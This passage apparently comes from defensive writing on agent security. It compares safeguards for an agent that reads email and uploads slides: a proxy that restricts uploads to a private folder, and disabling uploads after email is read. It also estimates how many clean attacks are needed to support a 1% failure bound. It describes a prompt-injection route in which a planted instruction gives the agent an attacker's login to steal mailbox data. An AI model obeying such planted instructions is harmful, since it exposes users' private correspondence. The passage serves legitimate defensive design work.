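A stronger option is a proxy that permits uploads only to a private folder in the user's storage account. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such limits hold regardless of the model's reasoning, though they make the agent somewhat less flexible. The proxy has to check the account as well as the site, because a planted instruction could give the agent the attacker's login for the same storage service. It also has to stop the agent from making the folder public. Yang's results give some support for a fixed rule here, since the rules he tested and the language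 models rarely missed the same actions. But the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they had not been written for, so the developer would need to write and test rules specifically for uploads.

The developer could also disable uploads for the rest of a session once the agent has read any email. This would protect the mailbox well, but the agent could no longer upload slides based on the user's correspondence. The private folder is probably the best choice for this product, because users still get their slides and can decide whom to share them with.

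Whichever option the developer chooses, the complete agent needs another 299 clean attacks to support the 1% bound. If users can choose their own tools, five optional tools give 32 combinations, and testing each to the same standard would take 9,568 clean attacks. The developer could instead test the agent with all five switched on and argue that every smaller set is at least as safe. That argument is often reasonable, since removing a tool usually removes a route for stealing data, but it would not hold if one of the tools also supplied a safeguard. For example, a mail connector might ask for approval when the browser does not.
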